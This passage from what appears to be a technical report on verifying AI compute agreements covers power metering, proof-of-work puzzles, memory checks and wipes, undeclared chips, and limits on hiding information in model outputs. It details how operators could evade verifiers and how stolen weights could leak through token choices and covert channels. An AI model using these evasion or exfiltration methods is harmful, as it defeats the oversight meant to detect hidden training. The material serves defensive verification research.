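The calculation also depends on how much work a chip can do in practice. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 multiplying 16-bit numbers at 247 trillion operations a second, 79 per cent of the published peak. Ordinary AI jobs often run even slower because the chip has to wait for data. If the verifier compares the work done with the published peak, an honest operator will seem to have a lot of spare capacity.

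Assuming a realistic speed makes the apparent gap smaller, but a dishonest operator with better software could then do more computation than the verifier thinks possible. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster as an open problem.

A power meter helps most when the declared workload is light. The formula by Kimpson and colleagues that gave a limit of about a quarter for an idle chip also covers busy ones. Let h be the share of the chip's published capacity that the declared work used. For their A100, with hidden work in 8-bit numbers, the limit is the smaller of

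2.13h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h),

measured in multiples of what the chip could do in that time in its declared 16-bit format. The first expression comes from energy. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used, and therefore more cover for something else. The second comes from time. It contains a 2 because this chip's published peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers.

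| Capacity used by declared work | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Most that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 79% | 1.94 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 97% | 2.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is a chip that is a little under half busy. The meter then can't rule out hidden work exceeding what the chip could normally do in the whole period. When declared work takes up nearly all the capacity, the lack of free time sets the limit, and the meter doesn't lower it. These limits are conservative, and the largest amount that Kimpson and colleagues actually hid was 0.41.

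They could lower the worst case to 0.059 only if the verifier reruns the declared work and knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran it. Nobody has a deployable way to learn that speed. Hidden work must also use at least as much energy per operation as the parts of a real language model that they measured, and the chip can't have been in a cold idle state. The figure applies to a single A100, and extending it to a whole data centre is an unsolved problem.

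Other monitoring methods identify the kind of work but not the amount. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites two studies that distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, one using the current a chip draws and the other using data the chip reports about itself. A verifier could use such a method to check that a cluster declared as a chat service was not training a model, but not to detect that the service had handled 5 per cent more requests than the operator declared.

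### Undeclared gains in efficiency

An operator could also free up capacity by working faster than it admits. Suppose a declared job takes 100 chip-hours with the declared software, but only 80 with software the operator keeps private. The verifier reruns the job with the declared software, measures 100 chip-hours and adds them to the total. The result is correct and the total looks complete, but 20 chip-hours were free for something else. On the cluster of 10,000 chips, this could free nearly 2,000 chips, about four times the 5 per cent gap.

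The bit-for-bit reruns that Cankaya proposes would expose private software that adds numbers in a different order, because the rounding would differ, but not a faster program that keeps the same order. The verifier could assume that each job ran at the speed of the best software it knows, but an honest operator with slower software would then appear to be hiding something.

Text generation leaves a different kind of spare capacity. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and when the batch contains only a few requests, this takes longer than the arithmetic. The arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting, and adding a request to the batch takes little extra time. The chip can be busy throughout the job and still have room for undeclared requests, so the verifier has to check how many requests were in each batch as well as how long the job took.

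### Puzzles for idle chips

When a chip has no other work, the verifier can keep it busy with a *proof of work*, a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. A chip that solves puzzles at full speed for an hour has no capacity left for another job during that hour. If the idle cluster had solved puzzles this way between 14:00 and 15:00, the verifier could have counted the hour as used.

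Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of puzzle in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. In one, the chip must find an input whose hash is below a given value. In another, it multiplies large matrices, which is also most of what a chip does when it runs a language model. Multiplying two matrices of the size they used, each with 32,768 rows and columns, takes about 70 trillion operations.

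The verifier can check the multiplication without repeating it. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the product with C × r. If C is wrong, the two will probably differ. Monfared and colleagues repeat the test five times, which takes about 30 billion operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the multiplication itself.

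In the next test, language models ran on the same chip as the puzzles. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, a model using 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzles somewhat, and one using 9 gigabytes slowed them more. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzles more.

These results show that a hidden job can affect the timing, but Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden job, so the results do not show how reliably a verifier could detect one. The time each puzzle takes also varies by chance, by about as much as the average time. A hidden job that used 5 per cent of the chip would raise that average by only about 5 per cent, so the verifier would need roughly 1,400 puzzles before the difference was twice the statistical uncertainty.

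The operator could also have another machine solve the puzzles. If that machine is an undeclared AI chip, the operator gains little, because it could have run the hidden job on that chip instead. The danger is a cheap machine that solves puzzles well but runs AI poorly, such as the specialised hash computers used to mine cryptocurrency. This is a good reason to prefer matrix puzzles, or hash puzzles that need a lot of fast memory.

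Puzzles also waste electricity and slow down useful work on the same chip. They make sense for an otherwise idle chip, although switching it off would be cheaper.

### Checking what is in memory

A hidden job needs memory as well as computing time. The verifier can fill a chip's memory with random data that the operator can't compress or quickly regenerate, then ask for parts of it at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another model, the answer arrives late.

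Monfared and colleagues put 60 gigabytes of such data on an H100. Across 550 tests, the chip took at least 350 milliseconds longer to answer when the data was in the server's main memory than when it was in the chip's own memory. When they loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, some of the data no longer fit on the chip and the answers slowed down noticeably.

These checks used almost no extra power and barely slowed other work, because the chip only had to respond at random times, about once a minute on average. But the data took up three-quarters of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the method is impractical for a chip running a large declared model.

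*A system overview* suggests avoiding this by asking for data that the operator says is already in memory, such as the weights of the declared model. The declared job's own data then fills the memory. The verifier still has to rule out answers from a neighbouring server. Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes one to two millionths. A device close to the server should be able to measure the difference, but according to *A system overview*, nobody has shown that this can be done over a data centre's network.

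Even a perfect memory check would miss some hidden work. An operator that uses the declared model to answer undeclared requests needs little extra memory, because the model's weights are already on the chip.

### Wiping memory

A memory wipe goes further and removes whatever the operator has stored, including a half-trained model. A hidden training run would then have to start again unless the operator had copied its results somewhere else, though the wipe doesn't show what ran before it. In the earlier example, the operator saved its secret model on a drive in the building, so wiping every drive on the site would have destroyed it.

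The engineering firm Amodo Design has built and tested such a procedure, and samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports the results. It has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random seed. From this, the machine calculates a label for every location in its memory.
2. The machine writes the labels over everything that was there before.
3. The verifier asks for labels at random locations and allows only a very short time for each answer.

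Each label depends on others:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)),

where H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which location n depends. A machine that kept its own data at location n would have to recalculate a long series of labels to answer. In Amodo's tests, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond that the designers allowed for an answer. Recalculating a missing label took at least 65,536, so the answer would come too late.

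This protection makes the wipe slow. To fill 130 gibibytes, the machine stores about 4.4 billion labels, but in the simplest version it has to calculate more than 2,000 times as many, which would take the test processor about 61 hours. Amodo made the wipe much faster by dividing the memory into smaller parts and filling them at the same time. Scaling up from these tests, the firm estimates that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

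That estimate leaves out the disks. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and averaged about 160 mebibytes a second, so the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes on a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might be faster.

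A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the operator's computing time. A 24-hour weekly wipe that included the disks would take up 14 per cent. Data centres that keep their disks separate from the AI servers could wipe the faster memory more often, but the verifier would need another way to check that nobody had saved a hidden model on the disks.

The whole system also has to be wiped at once, or the operator could move data from one device to another ahead of the wipe. Some memory will always be left unwiped because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to do the wiping. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. For larger systems, it hopes to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped, which could still hold a model with 2 billion parameters at four bits each. Network switches also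 have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates how small the remainder would have to be. A rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of chip memory, and a 1-gigabyte model takes up only 0.005 per cent of it. By the sampling formula, the verifier has to query about 60,000 random locations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a reserved area of that size. At one millisecond each, the queries take only a minute, though the verifier also needs time to calculate the correct answers.

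The post argues that wipes would be needed every few minutes to slow secret training substantially. Amodo's procedure is far too slow for that. The post calls frequent wipes "maybe impractical" and describes checking that declared work accounts for the memory in use as more promising.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of these methods apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. If N is the number of known chips and U the number of undeclared ones, the full limit is

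hidden chips ≤ (1 − v + e) × N + U.

Suppose a country declares a million chips and the verifier accounts for all but 5 per cent of their capacity. Up to 50,000 chips' worth of work could be hidden at the known sites. Another 50,000 chips in secret data centres would double that amount, and no measurement at the known sites would reveal them.

The main threshold in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is that verified work should account for more than 95 per cent of the computation at known sites. The post bases this threshold on the assumption that a developer might have about 5 per cent of its computing power in secret data centres. If a smaller share than that is unaccounted for at known sites, hiding work there adds little to what the developer could already do in secret. When the post appeared, its author knew of no prototype that had reached the threshold.

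The 5 per cent figure is a guess. For comparison, the post cites a median error of 15 per cent in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment, such as tanks and warheads. According to the post, AI chips should be easier to count than missiles, but it is doubtful that anyone could be sure whether China, for example, had diverted 5 per cent of its computing power to secret sites.

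Baker and colleagues warn that an operator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. They divide undeclared clusters into those inside known data centres and those at unknown sites. Chips scattered over many locations count as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Inspectors could check that chips have not gone to undeclared sites, and a register of individual chips would make this easier. Staff, intelligence agencies, satellite images and public information could provide further evidence.

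A register, like any other log, can be incomplete. Inspectors can pick 300 chips from it at random and confirm that each is where the operator says it is, but they can't pick a chip that was never listed. They need a count that doesn't come from the operator, such as the chipmakers' sales records. If the makers sold a country a million chips and inspectors can confirm only 970,000, then 30,000 are unaccounted for. Some of those will have broken down or been resold, and the operator would have to produce evidence of that.

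Harack, Trager and colleagues think that governments can learn a good deal about each other's chips and power supplies without cooperation, using methods such as satellite images and espionage (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). These methods could reveal the general scale of a country's AI infrastructure, but they can't reliably show what the chips are computing.

The two groups differ on how small a hidden site can be and still matter. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips running for months, but say that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical because leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. Harack and colleagues are deliberately more pessimistic and assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is right, inspectors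 have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a search for huge buildings with their own power stations could miss most of the hidden capacity.

Any fixed limit will also become harder to enforce. Chips are becoming faster and more numerous, and better algorithms get more out of each one, so a hidden share that is harmless today could be enough to train a dangerous model in a few years. Baker and colleagues think violations of a fixed limit probably can't be prevented indefinitely. They would focus verification on the most advanced systems, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become widely available.

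## Can the results of undeclared computation be kept from leaving?

A verifier may be able to limit how many bits of a hidden result leave a data centre, though it can't stop them all. This guarantees less than proof that nothing undeclared ran, because the operator can still do hidden work on any capacity the verifier couldn't account for. But if at most 5,000 unexplained bits can leave each second, a secret one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to get out.

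The operator trained a model on the idle cluster during the unlogged hour and saved it on a drive in the building. If the model can't leave, the operator can use it only on machines that the verifier is watching.

### From Lampson's confinement problem to the 1985 limits

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar problem on shared computers. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the system blocks forbidden files and messages, the program can still leak some information through side effects of its work. For example, the owner gets a copy of the bill, and the amount charged may depend on the data. Restricting the format of bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more drastic measures.

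A *covert channel* is a path by which information leaves a system without appearing in the record. Lampson believed that a system has a finite number of them, but that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Forbidding the program to call any other program would block them, but Lampson considered this impractical. Under another rule, the customer would decide in advance everything that outsiders could observe, and the system would enforce that decision, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement could take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggested a less demanding option, accepting some leakage but limiting its rate.

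The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for secure computers, set such limits. It classed covert channels as high-capacity if they could carry more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, because some were built so deeply into system designs that removing them would cost too much.

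At 1 bit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to leave, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A sensible limit on the output rate therefore depends on what the undeclared computation might produce.

The verifier of an AI cluster has a harder task than Lampson's customer, who could rely on trusted system software to enforce the rules. The cluster's operator owns the building and the machines, so the verifier has to prevent the operator from communicating secretly with its own hardware.

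### How the verifier checks what leaves

In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device on every outside link sends the verifier hashes of the traffic, and a protected facility later reruns a random sample of the declared work. The sender can often choose some fields in a network packet freely, such as port numbers, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides helped to generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.

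The hashes only show what left the building. An operator could send out meaningless text, store a copy and hand it over when asked, and the hashes would match. The rerun tests whether the declared model would have produced that text from those inputs.

The records contain customers' data and the operator's secrets, so both sides need to trust the facility. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper with a similar design, gives three options. The rerun could happen on the operator's machines inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or on the verifier's machines inside an enclosure the operator controls. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would avoid sharing the records but currently takes far more computation.

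Storing the records seems affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* considers a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about 22.5 million euros. That is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The volume is so large mainly because a common format for sending answers adds about 200 bytes of other data to each token. A more efficient format could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

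The operator also has to make sure the verifier can't guess the text from the hashes. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month, so it suggests grouping at least ten tokens. Larger groups protect the text better but require the facility to rerun more for each check.

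Engineers have built separate devices that clean, delay or hash network traffic at high speed, but the device that combines these functions exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. According to the paper, a small team should be able to build a demonstration in a few months.

### How much of an answer is unexplained?

The verifier needs a way to measure how well the declared computation accounts for what left. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* starts from the observation that the better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less room there is for hidden information. Information theory provides a standard measure of this. If the declared computation gives a token probability p, then

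unexplained information = −log₂ p bits.

A token has 0 unexplained bits if the verifier can predict it with certainty, 1 bit if its probability is 1/2, and 2 bits if its probability is 1/4.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to write its verdict. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. The verifier knows these probabilities but needs the random seed to repeat the draw, which in this example gives "approved". Even with the seed, a small difference in rounding could have led to a different token, so the probability of "approved" is slightly below 1.

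| Token that left | Probability without the seed | Unexplained bits | Probability with the seed | Unexplained bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| accepted | 0.25 | 2 | 0.009 | 6.8 |
| fine | 0.125 | 3 | 0.0005 | 11 |

Without the seed, the verifier can't tell whether chance or the operator chose a word, so even an honest answer has unexplained bits. The seed accounts for almost all of those bits, so a substituted word is easy to detect.

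The verifier adds up the unexplained bits for all the tokens in an answer. Suppose it accepts only answers whose total is at most b. Each acceptable answer then has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2ᵇ acceptable answers, and an operator that chooses among them can convey at most b bits. If the limit is 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry at most 50 hidden bits, or about six letters at the usual eight bits each.

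### What earlier tests of replay found

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this counting argument to protect a company's model from theft. They imagine an attacker who has taken over the servers that run the model and hides its weights in the answers sent to users. Anthropic already limits uploads to slow such theft, they report, but a company can't easily restrict the answers themselves, which can total about a terabyte a day. Their theorem treats the stolen weights as a random string of bits, so it applies equally to the results of a hidden computation.

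The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample. The server can calculate the probabilities at every position of a finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer again.

The server then scores each token by how likely it is that small numerical differences would have led the model to pick it with the recorded seed. The same group developed this score, Token-DiFR, in a companion paper, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Rinberg and colleagues report that *DiFR* used the score to detect, with almost perfect accuracy within 300 tokens, when a provider had secretly substituted a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per number.

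Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts from real users, with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Once the seed was fixed, rounding could change which token was chosen at only about 2 per cent of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of those positions and only one everywhere else, an answer can carry about 0.02 hidden bits per token. This figure assumes that the attacker can't find prompts where rounding affects a larger share of positions, which nobody has tested thoroughly.

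They therefore also calculated a more cautious limit by counting every token the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept n tokens, the choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so without checks, each token could carry about 17 bits. The checks reduced the limit to less than 0.5 per cent of that, or about 0.09 bits per token, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

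Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers will contain at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. The verifier therefore has to look for patterns across many answers. Rinberg and colleagues say there is no single right way to combine the scores, because an attacker could spread the information over users, answers or machines. In an online discussion with Naci Cankaya about a similar design, one reader pointed out that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever runs it.

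Checking a small sample of answers is enough to catch a large leak. Suppose an operator ignored the limit and used all 17 bits of every token to carry hidden data in some of its answers, each 500 tokens long. Each of those answers would carry about a kilobyte, so leaking a terabyte would take more than 900 million of them. A verifier that checked one answer in a million would expect to examine about 900 of the leaking answers.

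All these results depend on a log the attacker can't alter, an honest verification server, a sample the attacker can't predict, and no way for data to leave except in the answers. A company's security team can try to arrange these conditions inside its own building. A verifier who distrusts the whole company has to get the same assurances from its taps, the commitments and physical guards.

### From 0.1 bits per token to a terabyte in three days

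A tenth of a bit per token is very little for one answer, but a large cluster produces an enormous number of tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* rounds the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B up to 0.1 bits and applies it to 200,000 chips:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits per token = 40 million bits per second.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 40 megabits a second it would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to leave.

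Rinberg and colleagues estimate that leaking the same amount of data would take much longer, over 200 days. The two estimates are consistent, because Rinberg and colleagues assume that the company sends out only 1 terabyte of text a day. At 17 bits per token, the answers from 200,000 chips could carry about 74 terabytes a day. Under the same protection, the larger cluster's operator could therefore leak roughly 74 times as much data each day.

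The 40-megabit figure is a worst case. It assumes that every chip answers requests at full speed around the clock, and that the operator controls every answer and uses every hidden bit the verifier would tolerate. The operator would also need someone outside to collect the answers. An operator that answers real customers on most of its chips could send out much less hidden data. A cluster of a thousand chips, like the idle one, could send out at most 200 kilobits a second, so a terabyte would take about 15 months.

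But some of the assumptions could be too optimistic. The 0.1-bit figure comes from one fairly small model and ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker might find prompts and settings that leave more tokens uncertain. A useful model can also be much smaller than a terabyte. One with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes and could be copied out in less than four hours.

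### How exact replay lowers the limit

The 0.1 bits remain because the verifier has to tolerate differences in rounding. This tolerance is unnecessary if the operator records the batch sizes and other details needed for an exact replay. The right token then has a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0, so an honest answer has no unexplained bits. A single wrong token means that something has gone wrong or that the operator has changed the output.

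The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer exact replay, since an auditor who accepts approximate matches leaves room for hidden information. The table shows how lower limits affect the cluster of 200,000 chips.

| Unexplained bits per token | Most that answers could carry | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2 (no checks) | 6.9 gigabits a second | 19 minutes |
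| 0.1 | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| 0.02 | 8 megabits a second | 12 days |
| 0.001 | 400 kilobits a second | 231 days |
| 0 (exact replay) | Nothing through the choice of tokens | Cannot leave this way |

The last row also requires that the operator have no free choices in the replay recipe. If the operator could choose any of 1,024 seeds after seeing the prompt, each answer could carry up to 10 hidden bits and still replay exactly. To prevent this, the two sides could generate the seeds together, the same way as the random numbers for packets.

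Batch sizes are harder to fix in advance because they depend on how many requests arrive. Kernels whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch size avoid this problem, but they make undeclared requests in the batch harder to detect. A verifier should prefer these kernels if it mainly wants to limit what leaves, but perhaps not if it mainly wants to find undeclared requests.

If exact replay isn't possible, the device on the link could choose each token itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* suggests that the cluster could send it about 50 likely tokens and their scores. The device would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences, then return its choice. This would add less than 0.02 per cent to the time for each token, but nobody has yet shown that it works without making the answers worse.

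### Ways out other than the text

Even if exact replay prevents an operator from hiding information in the choice of tokens, the operator could hide it in when an answer breaks off and blame the interruption on a hardware fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses the fault rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 faults a day. In an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can carry at most 13 bits, so plausible faults could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The verifier could screen the records for suspicious fault rates, or the device could add fake faults.

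The timing and order of packets could carry much more information. If the device sends a fixed number of packets for each connection in a fixed order, only the opening and closing of connections can do so. This should reduce the leak substantially, according to the paper, which doesn't give a figure.

Besides answers, servers send data such as temperature readings and exact timestamps out of the data centre. A rerun can't reproduce this data and the device doesn't remove it, so the two sides would need rules on how much of it may leave.

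Training across several sites raises another problem, because traffic between them might reach unmonitored chips. A reader in the discussion with Naci Cankaya suggested that this could still work if the verifier monitored every site and checked that hashes of the data leaving one site matched hashes of the data arriving at another.

All of these limits assume that the tapped links are the only way out of the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how a verifier could make that assumption approximately true. It aims to limit leakage to a few thousand bits a second, because complete isolation would be far more expensive. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information that a physical signal can carry:

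C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise the operator can't predict. Sensors and inspections force the operator to keep any signal weak. To limit a frequency range of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

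MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks worth about $32 million. This doesn't include guards or inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars each time. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

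The post also makes what it calls a "strong claim", that the number of physical channels is finite and that a verifier can cover them all. Lampson also thought the number was finite but doubted that anyone could list every channel rigorously. The laws of physics limit what each known channel can carry, but the verifier can't apply a limit to a channel it has overlooked.

### What still gets through a low limit

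Short results can leave quickly even under a strict limit. This table compares the 1985 threshold, a limit of 5 kilobits a second like the one MIRI considers, and the worst case for 200,000 chips without exact replay.

| Hidden result | At 1 bit a second | At 5 kilobits a second | At 40 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (1 bit) | 1 second | Less than a millisecond | Less than a millisecond |
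| Encryption key (256 bits) | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| Page of text (3 kilobytes) | 7 hours | 5 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| 70-gigabyte model | 18,000 years | 3.5 years | 4 hours |
| One-terabyte model | 250,000 years | 51 years | 2.3 days |

An operator could run a hidden experiment for months to learn whether a new training method works better than its current one, and the answer would be a single bit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* concedes that trying to stop even single bits from leaving is "likely futile", and that the main remaining risk is hidden computation with a very short result. To limit that risk, the verifier has to account for the cluster's computing capacity as well as its outputs.

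The same paper's method doesn't limit covert information going into the data centre. Users can write whatever they like in a prompt, so the verifier can't predict the inputs as it can the outputs. An operator could send in instructions or data for a hidden job, and the verifier would record the traffic without recognising its purpose.

Even if the outputs perfectly match the declared computation, the chips may not have done all the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways an operator could exaggerate its use of computing power. It could claim to have run a job more times than it did, declare code containing useless calculations and skip them, or declare a job whose outputs it can predict with less computation. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to deal with. In all three cases, the declared work could account for every bit of the outputs while some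 of the chips were free for hidden work.

A related approach tries to rule out large training runs directly. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) argues that the work of answering requests naturally divides into separate pieces, while the work of training a leading model cannot be divided this way. A model can answer a request using its fixed weights, a limited prompt and a limited amount of computation, but each training step builds on the weights that the previous step changed. If the verifier can confirm that the cluster's work divides into separate pieces, it has evidence against a large training run, even one whose results never leave. A short hidden calculation could still fit within the limits on each piece.

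The limits in the table are rates, so the total that can leave grows for as long as the operator keeps the hidden result. At 5 kilobits a second, nearly 200 gigabytes could leave in ten years. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model that takes months or years to leave may be worthless by the time it is complete, because newer models will have overtaken it. This is reasonable to expect while AI is improving quickly, but less so under an agreement that has slowed progress. In that case, the verifier could use memory wipes to destroy the stored copy before the operator finishes sending it.

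## What can an auditor or inspector truthfully state?

An inspector can truthfully state what they looked for, where and when they looked, and how much they could have missed, but not that nothing else happened. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, because a company can owe money that isn't in its books and a state can hold uranium it never declared.

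### Debts that are missing from the books

Under ISA 315, as quoted by the accountancy body ACCA, a company's accounts are complete if "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

Debts need particular attention because a company looks healthier if it leaves some out, and managers can simply tell staff not to enter certain invoices. Auditors therefore carry out a *search for unrecorded liabilities*. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill lists the usual steps. For a firm whose financial year ends on 31 December, they look like this:

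1. The auditor asks managers how they make sure that the year-end accounts include every debt.
2. The auditor looks at large payments made soon after the year end and checks what they were for. If the firm paid a supplier 80,000 dollars on 14 January for goods that arrived on 20 December, it already owed the money on 31 December.
3. The auditor goes through purchase orders, delivery records and invoices that the firm has not matched with one another.
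4. The auditor asks suppliers how much the firm owes them, and includes suppliers to whom the books show a small debt or none.

The last step is useful because a supplier with a zero balance could be owed a debt that the books omit. Similarly, a cluster's verifier should pay special attention to the hours for which the log shows no work.

The search for omitted debts works because a supplier keeps its own invoice and will eventually want its money, which tends to lead to a payment that the auditor can find. A hidden training run creates no debt except to the electricity company, whose bill doesn't list individual jobs. If the operator leaves the trained model on a drive, there may be no later event that an auditor can trace back to the run.

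### "Reasonable assurance" and "material" errors

IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Even after a thorough search, they don't certify that the accounts are free of errors. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor has to reduce the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts to an acceptably low level.

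An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For a firm with a yearly profit of 10 million dollars, the auditor might set the threshold at 500,000. The auditor's opinion could then be right despite the unrecorded debt of 80,000, provided that the debt wasn't one of many such errors.

An auditor could more realistically give an opinion on whether a log is free of material omissions than confirm the much stronger claims AI companies often make, such as "every action is logged". Deciding which omissions are material is hard, though. An auditor can add up amounts of money and compare the total with a threshold, but the importance of an agent's action may have little to do with its size. One email to a journalist could matter more than a thousand routine refunds. Size is a better guide for workloads, and Baker and colleagues in effect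 set a materiality threshold by searching only for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months.

Auditors can also refuse a job. Zhao and colleagues borrow a rule from ISAE 3000, a standard for checking claims other than financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the auditor checks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the claim and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. If an operator asks an auditor to confirm that nothing ran on the idle cluster and offers only its own log as evidence, the auditor should decline or agree on a narrower question.

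### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, a state must declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declaration.

For about twenty years, inspectors focused on declared material at declared facilities and evaluated each facility separately. They checked for secret production at those facilities, but didn't look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. In 1991, the agency uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement but had given inspectors an incomplete declaration.

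The agency already had the legal authority to look beyond the material a state reports. When states negotiated the standard agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to reported material. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

North Korea soon tested this principle. Its declaration didn't match what inspectors found, so the agency asked for more information and for access to two more sites. North Korea provided neither. In April 1993, the board found that the agency was unable to verify that no material had gone to weapons. This wording let the board report North Korea for non-compliance without claiming to know what had happened to any missing material.

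In 1997, the board also approved a model for an *additional protocol*, a second agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Each state decides whether to accept one.

### What the "broader conclusion" says

The agency's strongest finding about a state is called the *broader conclusion*. It is available only for states with both agreements, and the wording has two parts. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency first reports that it found "no indication" of three things:

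- diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful activities
- undeclared production or processing at declared sites
- undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole

"On this basis", it then concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

If the state had a secret plant, the universal claim in the second part would be false, but the first part could still be true because it only describes what inspectors found. The words "on this basis" tie the claim to those findings, so quoting the claim alone makes the agency sound more certain than its evidence allows.

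How much "no indication" is worth also depends on how hard the inspectors looked. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, before drawing a conclusion the agency must do enough inspection work, evaluate all the relevant information it has about the state, and deal with any inconsistencies. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals.

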